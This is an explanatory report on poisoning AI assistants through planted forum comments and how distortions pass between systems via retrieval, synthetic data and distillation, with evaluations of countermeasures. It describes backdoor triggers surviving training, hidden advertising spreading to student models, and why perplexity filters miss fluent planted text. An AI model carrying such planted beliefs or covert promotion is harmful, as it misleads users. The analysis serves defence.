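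Later training on true statements can fail to undo the damage from false ones. In one version of the capitals experiment, Tian and Rizoiu continued training on true statements until the models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, the program then picked the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Models that had never read the false statements but received the same correction scored 88.4%. When the original training had contained both true and false statements, as public forums usually do, the corrected models scored 82.7%, so the damage seems to depend on whether falsehoods replaced the truth or appeared beside it.

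The effect of model size varied between experiments. Planted preferences faded more in larger models after tuning, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that trigger-activated behaviour survived clean post-training and grew stronger between 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured the overall loss of text quality instead of false beliefs, and found that a model's sensitivity depended on both its size and how far its training had progressed. The decline Graf and colleagues saw up to 1.3 billion parameters may therefore not continue in commercial models.

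### Comments on WordPress and comments on Reddit

The inclusion estimate is mainly about WordPress, the blogging and website software, which appeared on 85.2% of the comment pages in Graf and colleagues' appendix. Their list of platforms does not include Reddit, YouTube or Quora. Reddit limits crawlers and licenses its content to Google and OpenAI, so its posts probably reach those two companies mostly by routes other than Common Crawl.

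The first two numbers in the calculation therefore don't apply to Reddit. Comment sections are rare on the web, but almost every Reddit thread has one. A licensed feed would presumably deliver comments as text, without the extraction step that lost 28% of comments in the experiment. Based on these two differences alone, a Reddit comment could have a much better chance than 0.13%.

The filtering step could raise or lower the estimate. AI companies don't publish their full filters. A company that receives Reddit's votes along with its text could drop unpopular comments, and it could collect the data after moderators have removed spam. But as with Reddit Answers, a filter based on votes could favour a planted comment that had fooled readers.

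Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggested that developers measure the effects of poisoning by adding harmless text to a large training run and checking what remains at the end. A developer could test its own filters this way by adding invented comments to a private copy of Reddit's data and counting how many get through, which would put nothing false on the public web.

Developers can also give some sources extra weight, so that the model is trained on the same text more often. Zhang, Rando and colleagues report that this is common for Wikipedia. If a developer did the same with Reddit, the model would be trained several times on each planted comment that remained in the data, and an estimate based on the number of posts would understate its exposure to poisoned text.

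## Whether a distortion passes from one AI system to another

Once planted text has changed an assistant's answers, those answers can reach downstream models, meaning AI systems that take in another system's output. Suppose an assistant repeats the comment that the Ostrel grinder never jams. A shopping site might publish that answer as an article, which another assistant then retrieves. A developer might also train a new model on the first assistant's answers.

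Researchers have studied the retrieval of AI-written pages, training on synthetic data (text that a model generates for training), and distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. The last two overlap because a teacher's written answers are synthetic data.

### AI-written pages among cited sources

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked how many of the pages that AI search systems cite were written by AI. They put 712 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through the ordinary web interfaces. The questions came from people's earlier use of AI products and covered health (257), politics (175) and the environment (280). The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers extracted the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, classified 3,056 of those (16%) as AI-generated.

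The true share is probably higher. Pangram wrongly flagged none of 200 human-written texts from before 2022, but it missed about 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. This correction is rough, because people may have written some of the 105 articles and the cited pages included many other kinds of page. The share would be lower, at 11.6% of all cited pages, if none of the pages that the researchers couldn't read were AI-written.

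AI-generated pages made up about 27% of the pages Copilot cited, compared with 15% for Gemini, 8% for Perplexity and 7% for ChatGPT. By topic, the share was highest for health questions, at 16.3%, followed by the environment at 13.3% and politics at 11%. Allaham and Diakopoulos describe the problem as greatest for environmental questions, but that is true only of the number of AI-generated pages cited.

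Text written by AI isn't necessarily false. Many of the flagged pages on government sites came from PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical papers, where a scientist may have used a language model only to improve her English. Allaham and Diakopoulos didn't check whether the flagged pages were accurate, or whether their content came from another AI system's answer to a question. The 16% therefore measures how often AI text gets into the sources and doesn't show how often errors do.

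Reddit was among the sites with the most pages flagged as AI-generated, and Perplexity often cited flagged pages in its answers on health and politics. A Reddit user can paste a chatbot's answer into a thread, and another chatbot can then retrieve it as if it were a person's experience. But the 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9% of flagged pages. Most of the AI text came from sites that appeared once or twice, so a tracking firm's list of leading domains would leave those sites out.

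### Grokipedia in other companies' answers

Grokipedia is easier to track than thousands of obscure sites. It is an AI-written encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched on 27 October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. Fortune (2025) counted 885,279 articles on its second day. Visitors can suggest corrections but can't edit the text.

In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that GPT-5.2, then the newest model behind ChatGPT, had cited Grokipedia nine times while answering more than a dozen questions. According to *ChatGPT cites Elon Musk's Grokipedia as source multiple times* in The Indian Express, ChatGPT didn't cite Grokipedia when asked to repeat well-known misinformation about subjects such as the attack on the US Capitol, but did cite it on more obscure subjects, including the Iranian government's links to a telephone company. In one answer it repeated a debunked claim about the historian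 Richard Evans's work as an expert witness. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia, on petroleum production and Scottish ales. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources and shows its citations.

These examples confirm that assistants cite Grokipedia, but they cover too few questions to show how often. Storyboard18, an Indian marketing news site, reports larger counts that analytics firms gave to The Verge. Ahrefs found Grokipedia in about 263,000 of ChatGPT's answers to 13.6 million prompts, or 1.9%. It also found Grokipedia in about 8,600 Gemini answers, 7,700 Copilot answers, 567 AI Overviews and two Perplexity answers, but these counts are hard to compare without the number of prompts for each product.

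Profound put Grokipedia at only 0.01% to 0.02% of the links ChatGPT cites, while Ahrefs' 1.9% is the share of answers that cite it. Counting links instead of answers could explain the whole gap only if a typical answer had about 100 links or more, and Allaham and Diakopoulos counted about 15. The two firms probably also used different prompts or collected their data on different dates.

Stan Ventures (2026), a search-marketing firm, reports that citations to Grokipedia in AI Overviews and ChatGPT had collapsed by March 2026. Google had been demoting Grokipedia in its search results since February, and AI Overviews dropped its pages at nearly the same time. The firm concludes that AI citations follow Google rankings. This fits AI Overviews better than ChatGPT, which had stopped citing Grokipedia before Google's demotion was complete. The account comes from a marketing blog, so the exact timing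 is uncertain. If it is broadly right, a search engine can stop AI systems from citing an AI-written source even if no one corrects the source.

### Relay or a common source

When two AI systems make the same false claim, one may have got it from the other, or both may have got it from the same source. Their answers alone don't show which happened. If ChatGPT and Perplexity both state that the Ostrel never jams, Perplexity might have retrieved an article based on a ChatGPT answer. Or both might have retrieved the original coffee thread, or learned the claim from the same training data.

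Grokipedia illustrates how hard it is to tell whether an error came from another AI system. Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that its articles often copy Wikipedia almost entirely. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* compared 10,000 pairs of articles on the same subjects and rated 83% of the Grokipedia pages as having above-average similarity in meaning to Wikipedia. An assistant that cites Grokipedia may therefore be repeating an error that a Wikipedia editor introduced. The claim about Evans is better evidence that an error passed between AI systems, because ChatGPT cited Grokipedia in the answer that repeated it. Confirming this would require knowing that the claim appeared nowhere else in ChatGPT's training data or search results.

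Forum posts can enter Grokipedia too. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that the AI-written encyclopedia cites Stormfront, a white nationalist forum, 42 times. ChatGPT has cited Grokipedia, so a claim could pass from the forum to ChatGPT through Grokipedia. Indicator's count doesn't show that any particular claim has done so, and some of the 42 citations may be in articles about Stormfront itself.

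Shared mistakes can help trace a distortion from one AI system to another, just as they help scholars work out which copy of an old manuscript a scribe used. If an AI-written article changes a detail of a forum post and another system repeats the changed version, the article is the likely source, because two systems that had each read only the original would seldom make the same change.

Researchers could also block a system's access to the original page, leave the AI-written copy available, and check whether the claim still appears. This may have happened by accident in the rabies case, if DuckDuckGo could no longer search Reddit fully and had only the copy on the fake news site WKNA49. That site appears to run largely on AI, so the claim probably passed from one AI system to another. Of the cases in the earlier sections, this one comes closest to a complete chain from a forum post through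 AI-written text to an AI answer.

### Training on synthetic data

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether poison in a model reaches the synthetic data it generates. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on example conversations, 2% of which contained a planted message. In one test, the message was that the mathematical constant e is about 3.1415926, which is actually the value of pi. They then gave the poisoned model general prompts and measured the infection rate, the share of its answers that contained the message.

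Models poisoned with a false value of e repeated it in 84% to 100% of direct tests, but it appeared in only 0.2% to 1.1% of their synthetic answers. Liang and colleagues summarize the infection rate across their tests as below 0.1%, though several of their detailed results are higher.

They explain this by the prompts. Developers usually generate synthetic data from broad collections of questions, which rarely touch the poisoned subject. Liang and colleagues examined 4.3 million prompts from three public datasets and found that at most 0.24% of any dataset concerned one of the poisoned subjects. If a model produces the planted message only when a prompt raises the subject,

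infection rate = share of prompts on the subject × share of those answers that contain the message.

Even a model that always repeated the message would then have an infection rate of at most 0.24%. Planting more text could raise only the second factor, because the developer chooses the prompts. The highest rate, 1.1%, exceeds this limit, so the explanation is incomplete, but it accounts for most of the decline.

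In the test closest to covert promotion, the goal was to make the model recommend a particular company, and the infection rate was at most 0.06%. But the ordinary poisoning had hardly worked on the first model, which gave the planted recommendation in 0% to 5% of direct tests. There was little distortion to pass on, so the low infection rate does not show that a successful promotion would fade when passed to another model.

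Even a tiny percentage of a large dataset can be many texts. At an infection rate of 0.1%, a synthetic dataset of 10 million answers would contain 10,000 copies of the message. If the number of copies matters more than their share, as it did for the hidden triggers in Souly and colleagues' experiment, dilution would give less protection than one would expect from the percentages. Neither study tested whether this holds for false claims.

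Liang and colleagues then put the message inside ordinary answers about other subjects in the first model's training data, instead of adding separate examples about the target subject. The model learned to bring up the message without being asked a relevant question, so the developer's choice of prompts no longer kept it out.

| Planted message | Infection rate, ordinary poisoning | Highest rate after the change | Rate when a language model blended the message in |
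|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable opinions of a politician | 0% to 0.2% | 86% | 23% |
| False value of e | 0.2% to 1.1% | 62% | 14% |
| Recommendation of a company | 0.02% to 0.06% | 88% | 58% |

Liang and colleagues report that models trained on synthetic data from a poisoned model showed the planted behaviour about as often as the poisoned model did, so synthetic data can carry a distortion from one model to another.

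The researchers, however, altered a developer's fine-tuning data directly, which someone posting on Reddit can't do. A model that gives a false value of e in 62% of its answers to general prompts would also be hard to overlook. The ordinary version is the better guide to a planted comment about one product, because the comment would mainly affect answers about that product.

Some synthetic data comes from rewriting existing web pages instead of answering questions. Any text planted in those pages is then part of the prompt, so this kind of dilution doesn't occur. In Graf and colleagues' rewriting test, about two-thirds of the planted comparisons survived.

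### What a student learns from its teacher

Developers use distillation mainly to make small, cheap models that behave like larger ones. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small "student" model also picks up hidden advertising from the larger "teacher" model whose answers it is trained on. Their teacher had 9 billion parameters and was trained on 10,000 examples covering 20 tasks. Their student had 2 billion parameters and was trained on the teacher's answers to 5,000 prompts covering ten other tasks.

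In the narrow version of the test, the researchers planted 25 examples in the teacher's training data (0.25% of the total). Each was a product review summary containing an advertisement for Gibble, an invented company. A broad version used 50 examples from various tasks. The table shows how often each model then advertised Gibble.

| Test | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow version, review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
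| Narrow version, other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| Broad version, tasks used in distillation | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| Broad version, tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies the bias. The evidence for this is good on the new tasks, where the student advertised Gibble six times as often as the teacher, but weak on the review summaries. The percentages for the summaries are averages of three training runs, with reported margins of 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student, so the 7.5-point difference could be chance. It is safer to conclude that the student learned to advertise Gibble in summaries about as often as the teacher did.

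This differs greatly from the near-disappearance that Liang and colleagues found, and the choice of prompts probably explains much of the difference. Review summaries were one of the student's ten tasks, so about 10% of the distillation prompts could elicit the advertisement. In the public datasets that Liang and colleagues examined, that share was at most 0.24%. A company that distils a shopping assistant will constantly ask its teacher about products, so any planted preference will have many chances to appear.

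The planted examples were again in instruction-tuning data. Chaudhari and colleagues imagine that a dishonest contractor paid to write examples plants them, rather than a member of the public. Reddit's chief executive says that AI companies also use Reddit posts in post-training, so the public may have a way to influence this stage. But a forum comment would first have to become a training example, and this experiment doesn't measure how often that happens.

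### Text or output probabilities

A student model can learn from the teacher's text or from its output probabilities. At each point in an answer, the teacher assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. The text shows only the one it selected, while the probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. A company distilling its own model has access to these probabilities, but an outside customer may see only the text.

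Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teacher models to answer normally unless the prompt contained a trigger, which made the teachers refuse to help 99% to 100% of the time. Student models then learned from the teachers' responses to 3,000 general questions. None of this material was meant to teach the refusal. The table shows how often the students refused when the prompt contained the trigger that transferred best.

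| Student | Before distillation | After learning from text | After learning from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0% | 0% | 19% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0% | 3% | 69% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 1.5% | 0% | 56.5% |
| Gemma, 4 billion parameters | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |

The refusals hardly passed through text. A teacher that never sees the full trigger during distillation doesn't write refusals, so its text contains none for the student to copy. Its probabilities can still differ slightly from a normal model's at many points, and the student can learn from those differences. The trigger in the table consisted of common words that also appeared separately in the questions, which probably helped the refusals pass through probabilities. With the other three triggers, students that learned from probabilities refused at most 46% of the time.

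Both methods passed a teacher's knowledge of a test on to its students. The researchers trained other teachers on science questions from two benchmarks, then distilled students from them on unrelated material. On the ARC-Challenge benchmark, the smallest student scored 57.3% after learning from the text of a teacher trained on the benchmark's practice questions, compared with 49.2% after learning from an ordinary teacher. It gained about as much when the text consisted only of number sequences. The evidence from the other benchmark, GPQA, is weaker. With number sequences, the gap between the two teachers' students was 1.5 points, or three of 198 questions.

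Transfer therefore depends on the property being transferred as well as the method. The Gibble advertisements had no trigger and appeared openly in the teacher's answers, so the student could learn them from text. When Chaudhari and colleagues gave their student models the teacher's probabilities instead, advertising increased by no more than about 4 points. A secret trigger does not show in ordinary text, so a student could not learn it from that text.

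A false belief about one coffee grinder would fall somewhere between these cases. It has no secret trigger, but it shows only when someone asks about grinders. Distillation through text would probably pass the belief on only if the prompts covered grinders. It is an open question whether distillation through probabilities could pass it on with unrelated prompts. The models in Mansurov and colleagues' study were small, and most conditions had only one training run, so the exact percentages could change if the experiments were repeated.

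### The whole chain as a product

For a planted post to affect a downstream system, four things have to happen. The post persists (S), an assistant repeats it (A), the assistant's output enters another system's inputs (I), and that system expresses the claim (B). For a single answer from the assistant, the probability of the whole chain is

Pr[S] × Pr[A | S] × Pr[I | S, A] × Pr[B | S, A, I].

The second factor already includes the chance that the assistant retrieves the post. The table lists the closest measurements for each step.

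| Step | Closest measurement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Post persists | No figure | Zhang and colleagues' simulated comments faced no moderators |
| Assistant repeats it | 18% to 31% of reports with full threads, 10% for varied supplement questions with snippets (Zhang and colleagues) | Open agents, simulated edits |
| Output enters another system through retrieval | 16% of readable cited pages were AI-written (Allaham and Diakopoulos) | No check for false claims |
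| Output enters through synthetic data | 0% to 1.1% of generated answers (Liang and colleagues) | Ordinary poisoning, placed in fine-tuning data |
| Other system expresses it after retrieval | 30% to 53% of reports after exposure (Zhang and colleagues) | Planted text was in forum threads, not AI-written pages |
| Student expresses it after distillation | 76.9% of review summaries (Chaudhari and colleagues) | Planted examples came from the student's own task |

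None of these studies follows one planted post through all four steps. Multiplying their percentages would not give a meaningful estimate, because each comes from a different system and a different kind of planted text. The 76.9% also combines the last two steps, since it depends on both how often the advertisement appeared in the teacher's answers and how well the student learned it.

The 16% also doesn't measure how often a distortion passes from one AI system to another, because it is a share of the pages that assistants cite. Measuring that would require the share of assistants' answers that someone publishes and another system later retrieves. That share could be tiny, since most chatbot answers stay in private conversations.

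Even so, a tiny chance per answer can add up. In an invented example, the Ostrel comment has a 50% chance of persisting, and an assistant repeats it in 20% of its answers about grinders. One in 100 of those answers becomes a web page that another system retrieves, and that system then repeats the claim 40% of the time. For one answer, the chance of the whole chain is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500.

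If the assistant answers 1,000 such questions while the comment is online, and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of them reaches the other system is

1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.01)^1000 = 86%.

The probability of the whole chain rises to 0.5 × 0.86 × 0.4, or about 17%. The true increase would be smaller because real answers aren't independent. An assistant that misses the thread once may miss it again for the same reason.

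The claim can also become harder to question as it passes between systems. If the assistant drops the first person, as Reddit Answers does, the next system has no sign that the claim began as one customer's comment. An article that repeats the claim stays online even if a moderator deletes the comment.

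## What tests of countermeasures show

Deleting a planted comment from a forum does little good once other websites have copied it, so AI search systems need their own defences. Zhang and colleagues tested several on the open agents from their poisoning study. They blocked user-generated platforms, looked for signs of manipulation in the retrieved text, and compared poisoned reports with clean ones.

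### Blocking user-generated platforms

The researchers gave Co-STORM a list of eight platforms to ignore (Reddit, YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia, Instagram, TikTok, Medium and Quora) and ran all 176 questions with and without the list. Blocking these platforms necessarily stops the simulated attack, which altered only pages on them, so the researchers were testing how much worse the reports would be.

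A language model graded each report from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The researchers also measured source diversity, which is 1 minus the average similarity in meaning between the sources.

| Average per question | All sources | Eight platforms blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Words in the report | 547 | 514 |
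| Quality score | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Source diversity | 0.604 | 0.585 |

These results barely support the claim in Zhang and colleagues' abstract that blocking "degrades the quality of generated reports". The reports were 6% shorter and had 13% fewer citations, but their quality score fell by only 0.04 points. The researchers give no margin of error for that drop, so it could be due to chance.

They reply that the scores aren't sensitive enough. In their view, the grade mostly reflects how well the underlying model writes, and the diversity measure misses what distinguishes forum comments, such as informal language and first-hand experience. They are probably right. The grading model cannot detect that a report on coffee grinders has lost the only owner's account of the Ostrel jamming. But this shows only that the test could have missed a loss of quality. A better test would use product defects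 that forum users noticed first and the manufacturer later confirmed, and count how many the agent found with and without the forums.

The loss could also differ between agents. Co-STORM didn't run extra searches to replace the blocked pages, and an agent that did might lose less. OmniThink might lose more, because it retrieves fewer pages and a larger share of them come from these platforms. Blocking would most hurt people whose questions only other users can answer, and honest contributors whose advice would no longer appear in AI answers.

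A fixed list also misses false text on other sites, such as the fake news site behind DuckDuckGo's rabies answer or the journalist's website with the hot-dog ranking. The fall in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit isn't a test of blocking either, because its cause is unknown.

### Detecting planted text

Some older poisoning methods automatically assemble words until a retriever ranks the text highly, and the result often reads like gibberish. Defenders can catch such text by its perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts each next word. Perplexity is higher for odd text than for fluent text.

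Zhang and colleagues tested this on planted comments. They used perplexity and two related measures to compare 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine snippets of similar length. The detection score in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen planted snippet looks more fluent than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 would be perfect detection.

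| Measure (lower means more fluent) | Genuine snippets | Planted snippets | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 3.51 | 3.29 | 0.675 |
| Log-rank | 1.88 | 1.78 | 0.615 |
| Binoculars | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.650 |

The planted text was more fluent than real comments on all three measures, so a filter that discards odd text would do worse than guessing. Given one planted snippet and one real one, it would discard the real one 67.5% of the time.

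A defender could reverse the filter and discard the most fluent text, but this would also remove many genuine comments. If the perplexity scores follow bell curves with the published averages and spreads, a cutoff that caught half of the planted snippets would also discard about 31% of the genuine ones. If one snippet in 1,000 were planted, the filter would discard more than 600 genuine snippets for each planted one it caught. Comments from people who write clearly would be the most likely to be removed.

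A detector based on a better model than GPT-2, a small model from 2019, might work somewhat better. Each altered snippet also contained genuine text, which makes it harder to distinguish from an unaltered one. GPT-4o-mini wrote the planted text, so the results may not apply to advertisements that people write.

A language model could also read each retrieved snippet and judge whether it is manipulative. Screening only user-generated pages would add about two model calls per question for Co-STORM, five for STORM and one or two for OmniThink, which is 7% to 11% more than they already make. Screening every page would add 33% to 61%. The AI company would pay for this and might pass the cost on to its customers.

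Zhang and colleagues calculated these costs but didn't measure the screener's accuracy, which could be low because a planted sentence praising a restaurant looks much like one a satisfied diner would write. A small model trained for the task would be cheaper to run, but the researchers say that no suitable set of labelled examples exists. They also expect such a model to lag behind new marketing techniques and to discard honest posts that mention a brand. Reddit's records of removed marketing posts might provide some examples, though only of posts that Reddit caught.

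### Comparing finished reports

In their last test, the Cornell Tech researchers looked for traces of the attack in the report itself. For each successful attack, they measured how similar the poisoned report was to the clean report on the same question. The baseline was the similarity between clean reports on different questions within the same topic.

| Agent | Poisoned and clean reports, same question | Two clean reports, different questions |
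|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 0.857 | 0.723 |
| STORM | 0.889 | 0.796 |
| OmniThink | 0.858 | 0.758 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a poisoned report is at least as plausible as a clean one and that output filtering doesn't work. Their comparison can't show this, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions, whether or not one includes an invented restaurant. The right baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. A real defender also has no clean report to compare with, since anyone who had one could give it to the user.

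The test shows that an attack can leave most of a report unchanged, so similarity between whole reports is a poor way to detect it. Comparing names might work better, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. A system could answer each question twice, once without user-generated pages, and flag any product that appears only in the version that used them. This would flag Sol Azteca, but also a good family restaurant that only local diners have written about. It would also roughly double the cost of each answer.

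### Reddit's enforcement

Reddit can protect every AI system from a planted comment by removing it before any of them retrieves it. According to Bloomberg, Reddit announced on 6 July 2026 that its improved automated systems had caught 25,000 "spammy posts and comments" a day in the first quarter. The systems look for suspicious signals when someone opens an account, and language models search for coordinated activity that older tools missed.

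The number is small compared with everything people post. Users wrote 2.2 billion posts and comments between July and December 2025, or about 12 million a day, according to *Sharing our latest Transparency Report and Rule 1 Updates*, a post by u/ailewu, a member of Reddit's policy team. If people kept posting at the same rate in early 2026, the systems caught about 0.2% of the total. This could be most of the spam or very little of it, because Reddit's figure doesn't include what the systems missed.

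Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, also says the site blocks up to 23 million spam views a day. PPC Land (2026) explains that these are views the spam would have received if Reddit hadn't caught it first. If this figure and the 25,000 cover the same material, each item would have had about 920 views. But views by people are a poor measure of the danger to AI answers, because an AI system can repeat a comment to many people even if few scroll down to it at the bottom of an old thread.

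Social Media Today treats the 23 million views as a sign that inauthentic activity has increased significantly, while Reddit attributes the growth in detected spam mainly to better tools. Reddit also says that users now see 20% less spam. Bloomberg and Social Media Today report this as a drop from a year earlier, but Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* reports it as a drop from the previous three months, which would be much faster progress.

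All these figures come from Reddit, which has a commercial interest in them, and none of the reports mentions an outside check. Independent reviewers could test the claims by examining a random sample of comments that Reddit's systems let through.

Reddit revokes nearly 2 million inauthentic votes each day, which may be the most relevant figure for Reddit Answers. The feature favours comments with high scores, so removing false votes should make planted comments less likely to appear, but only if Reddit removes the votes before the feature uses the thread.

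Reddit has also tried to make automated accounts easier to recognize. In April 2026 it introduced an "App" label for permitted bots and said it was removing 100,000 automated accounts a day. Reddit may ask suspicious-looking accounts to confirm that a human runs them, and may restrict those that fail. PPC Land reports that these checks are rare and don't apply to the whole site. They also can't establish whether the human is honest, so the paid members that the moderators of r/biohackers complained about would pass.

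Stricter checks would probably also catch more honest users. *On Being Officially Classed as a Robot* describes how Reddit banned a genuine account as a bot. The blogger then had to replace links to Reddit posts with links to archived copies. One undated complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but users clearly bear the consequences when it does.

Volunteer moderators made more than 52% of Reddit's post and comment removals between July and December 2025, according to Bloomberg. Their job became harder when Reddit let users hide their posting history, which moderators had used to spot coordinated accounts. Reddit's automated systems don't depend on that history being visible.

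Moderators also have little time. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM places content on Reddit for brands, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some of her agency's posts within a day. Reddit has since removed some of them, and she said the agency keeps publishing new ones. Some of her customers moderate their own subreddits, so the volunteer responsible for removing covert advertising there may be the advertiser. Ahmed benefits from making her service sound effective, but her admission that Reddit removes her posts is more credible because it doesn't help her sales.

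Engadget reports that Reddit now acts within five seconds of detecting a violation, but mentions this in connection with hate and violence. With subtle advertising, most of the delay probably comes before detection.

### Ranking, confirmation and labels

AI companies could keep Reddit among their sources but rank more reliable sites above it. In Chen and Koudas's data, ChatGPT cited the top search results far more often than lower ones, so ranking a page lower might greatly reduce its influence. Consistent with this, AI Overviews reportedly cited Grokipedia less when Google demoted it.

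Deciding which sources are reliable is difficult. The content-injection barrier could serve only as a rough guide, because falsehoods can also reach trusted sites. The peer-reviewed paper that cited bixonimania as a real disease would probably have ranked above a forum comment explaining the hoax. Such ranking would benefit established publishers, while small websites and forum users would lose readers even when they were right.

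A system could instead state a claim only if two independent sources support it. This rule would have kept Sol Azteca out of the reports in the one-page Cornell Tech test, because only the altered page mentioned it. Similar checking helped some agents in Luo and colleagues' survey.

However, a system that only counts pages would treat coordinated pages as confirmation of a claim. This would have happened in the three-page tests, where up to three altered pages promoted the same invented target, and with the coordinated documents in Pan and colleagues' test. Such a system would also count copies as separate sources. The rabies story appeared on both Reddit and WKNA49 but had only one source. A system would have to recognize a common source from shared wording or unusual details, and search for evidence against a claim as well as for it.

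The AI company would pay for the extra searches, and users would wait longer. The rule would do more harm to people asking about little-known subjects. If the Ostrel had gone on sale last week and only one owner had reported that the handle snapped, the rule would hide a true and useful warning.

Telling readers how little evidence there is would avoid that loss. The system could write that one Reddit user says her Ostrel hasn't jammed in two years, instead of stating that the Ostrel handles light roasts. This would restore the personal voice that Reddit Answers removes. But the system would have to trace each claim to a particular comment instead of just a page, which may be impossible when it receives only a search snippet.

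A label like this doesn't distinguish an honest customer from a paid one, so readers still have to judge for themselves, and many may ignore the label. Researchers could test whether they do by showing two groups the same answer, with the label for only one group, and asking which grinder they would buy. Using invented products would avoid putting any real company's sales at risk.

### Filters for training data

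Individual claims are much harder to label once a comment has become training data, so developers have to deal with planted text before training. Graf and colleagues propose several ways to do this but don't test them.

Comment-aware extraction would separate readers' comments from the article above them, so that a false comment could no longer pass the filters because the article is good. A developer could then delete the comments, which would block false ones wherever the software recognized the comment section but would also remove honest ones. Or the developer could filter the comments separately, for example by quality or age. The Cornell Tech results on fluency suggest that a quality filter might favour planted comments.

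A developer could also give less weight to pages that accept comments from people without an account. If the developer kept only one in ten of these pages, someone using them to place 250 documents would need about 8 million attempts instead of 820,000. But the developer would also lose nine-tenths of the articles on those pages, most of which are probably fine. Removing only the comments would discard less useful text.

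Comparing snapshots means checking successive crawls of the same page and flagging it if new comments have appeared. This could reveal a campaign that adds comments to many old articles, but it would also flag any lively discussion and miss a comment planted before the first crawl. The developer would have to store and compare several copies of each page.

Website owners could reduce the problem by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and using tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress could have the largest effect, since it runs most of the comment pages in Graf and colleagues' data. When the researchers set up private copies with default settings, WordPress accepted automated comments without an account. A stricter default might protect many sites whose owners never change the settings. Those sites would probably get fewer comments, and readers would have to register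 before posting.

Most of these ideas don't transfer easily to Reddit. Deleting the comments from a thread would leave only the opening post. A filter that blocks pages where people can comment without an account wouldn't block Reddit, which requires one. Comparing snapshots would make almost any active thread look suspicious.

Snapshots could still help by showing which comments had disappeared. A developer with licensed access to Reddit could wait a few months before training on a comment and discard it if moderators had removed it by then. The model would have less information about recent products, and the developer would benefit from the moderators' unpaid work.
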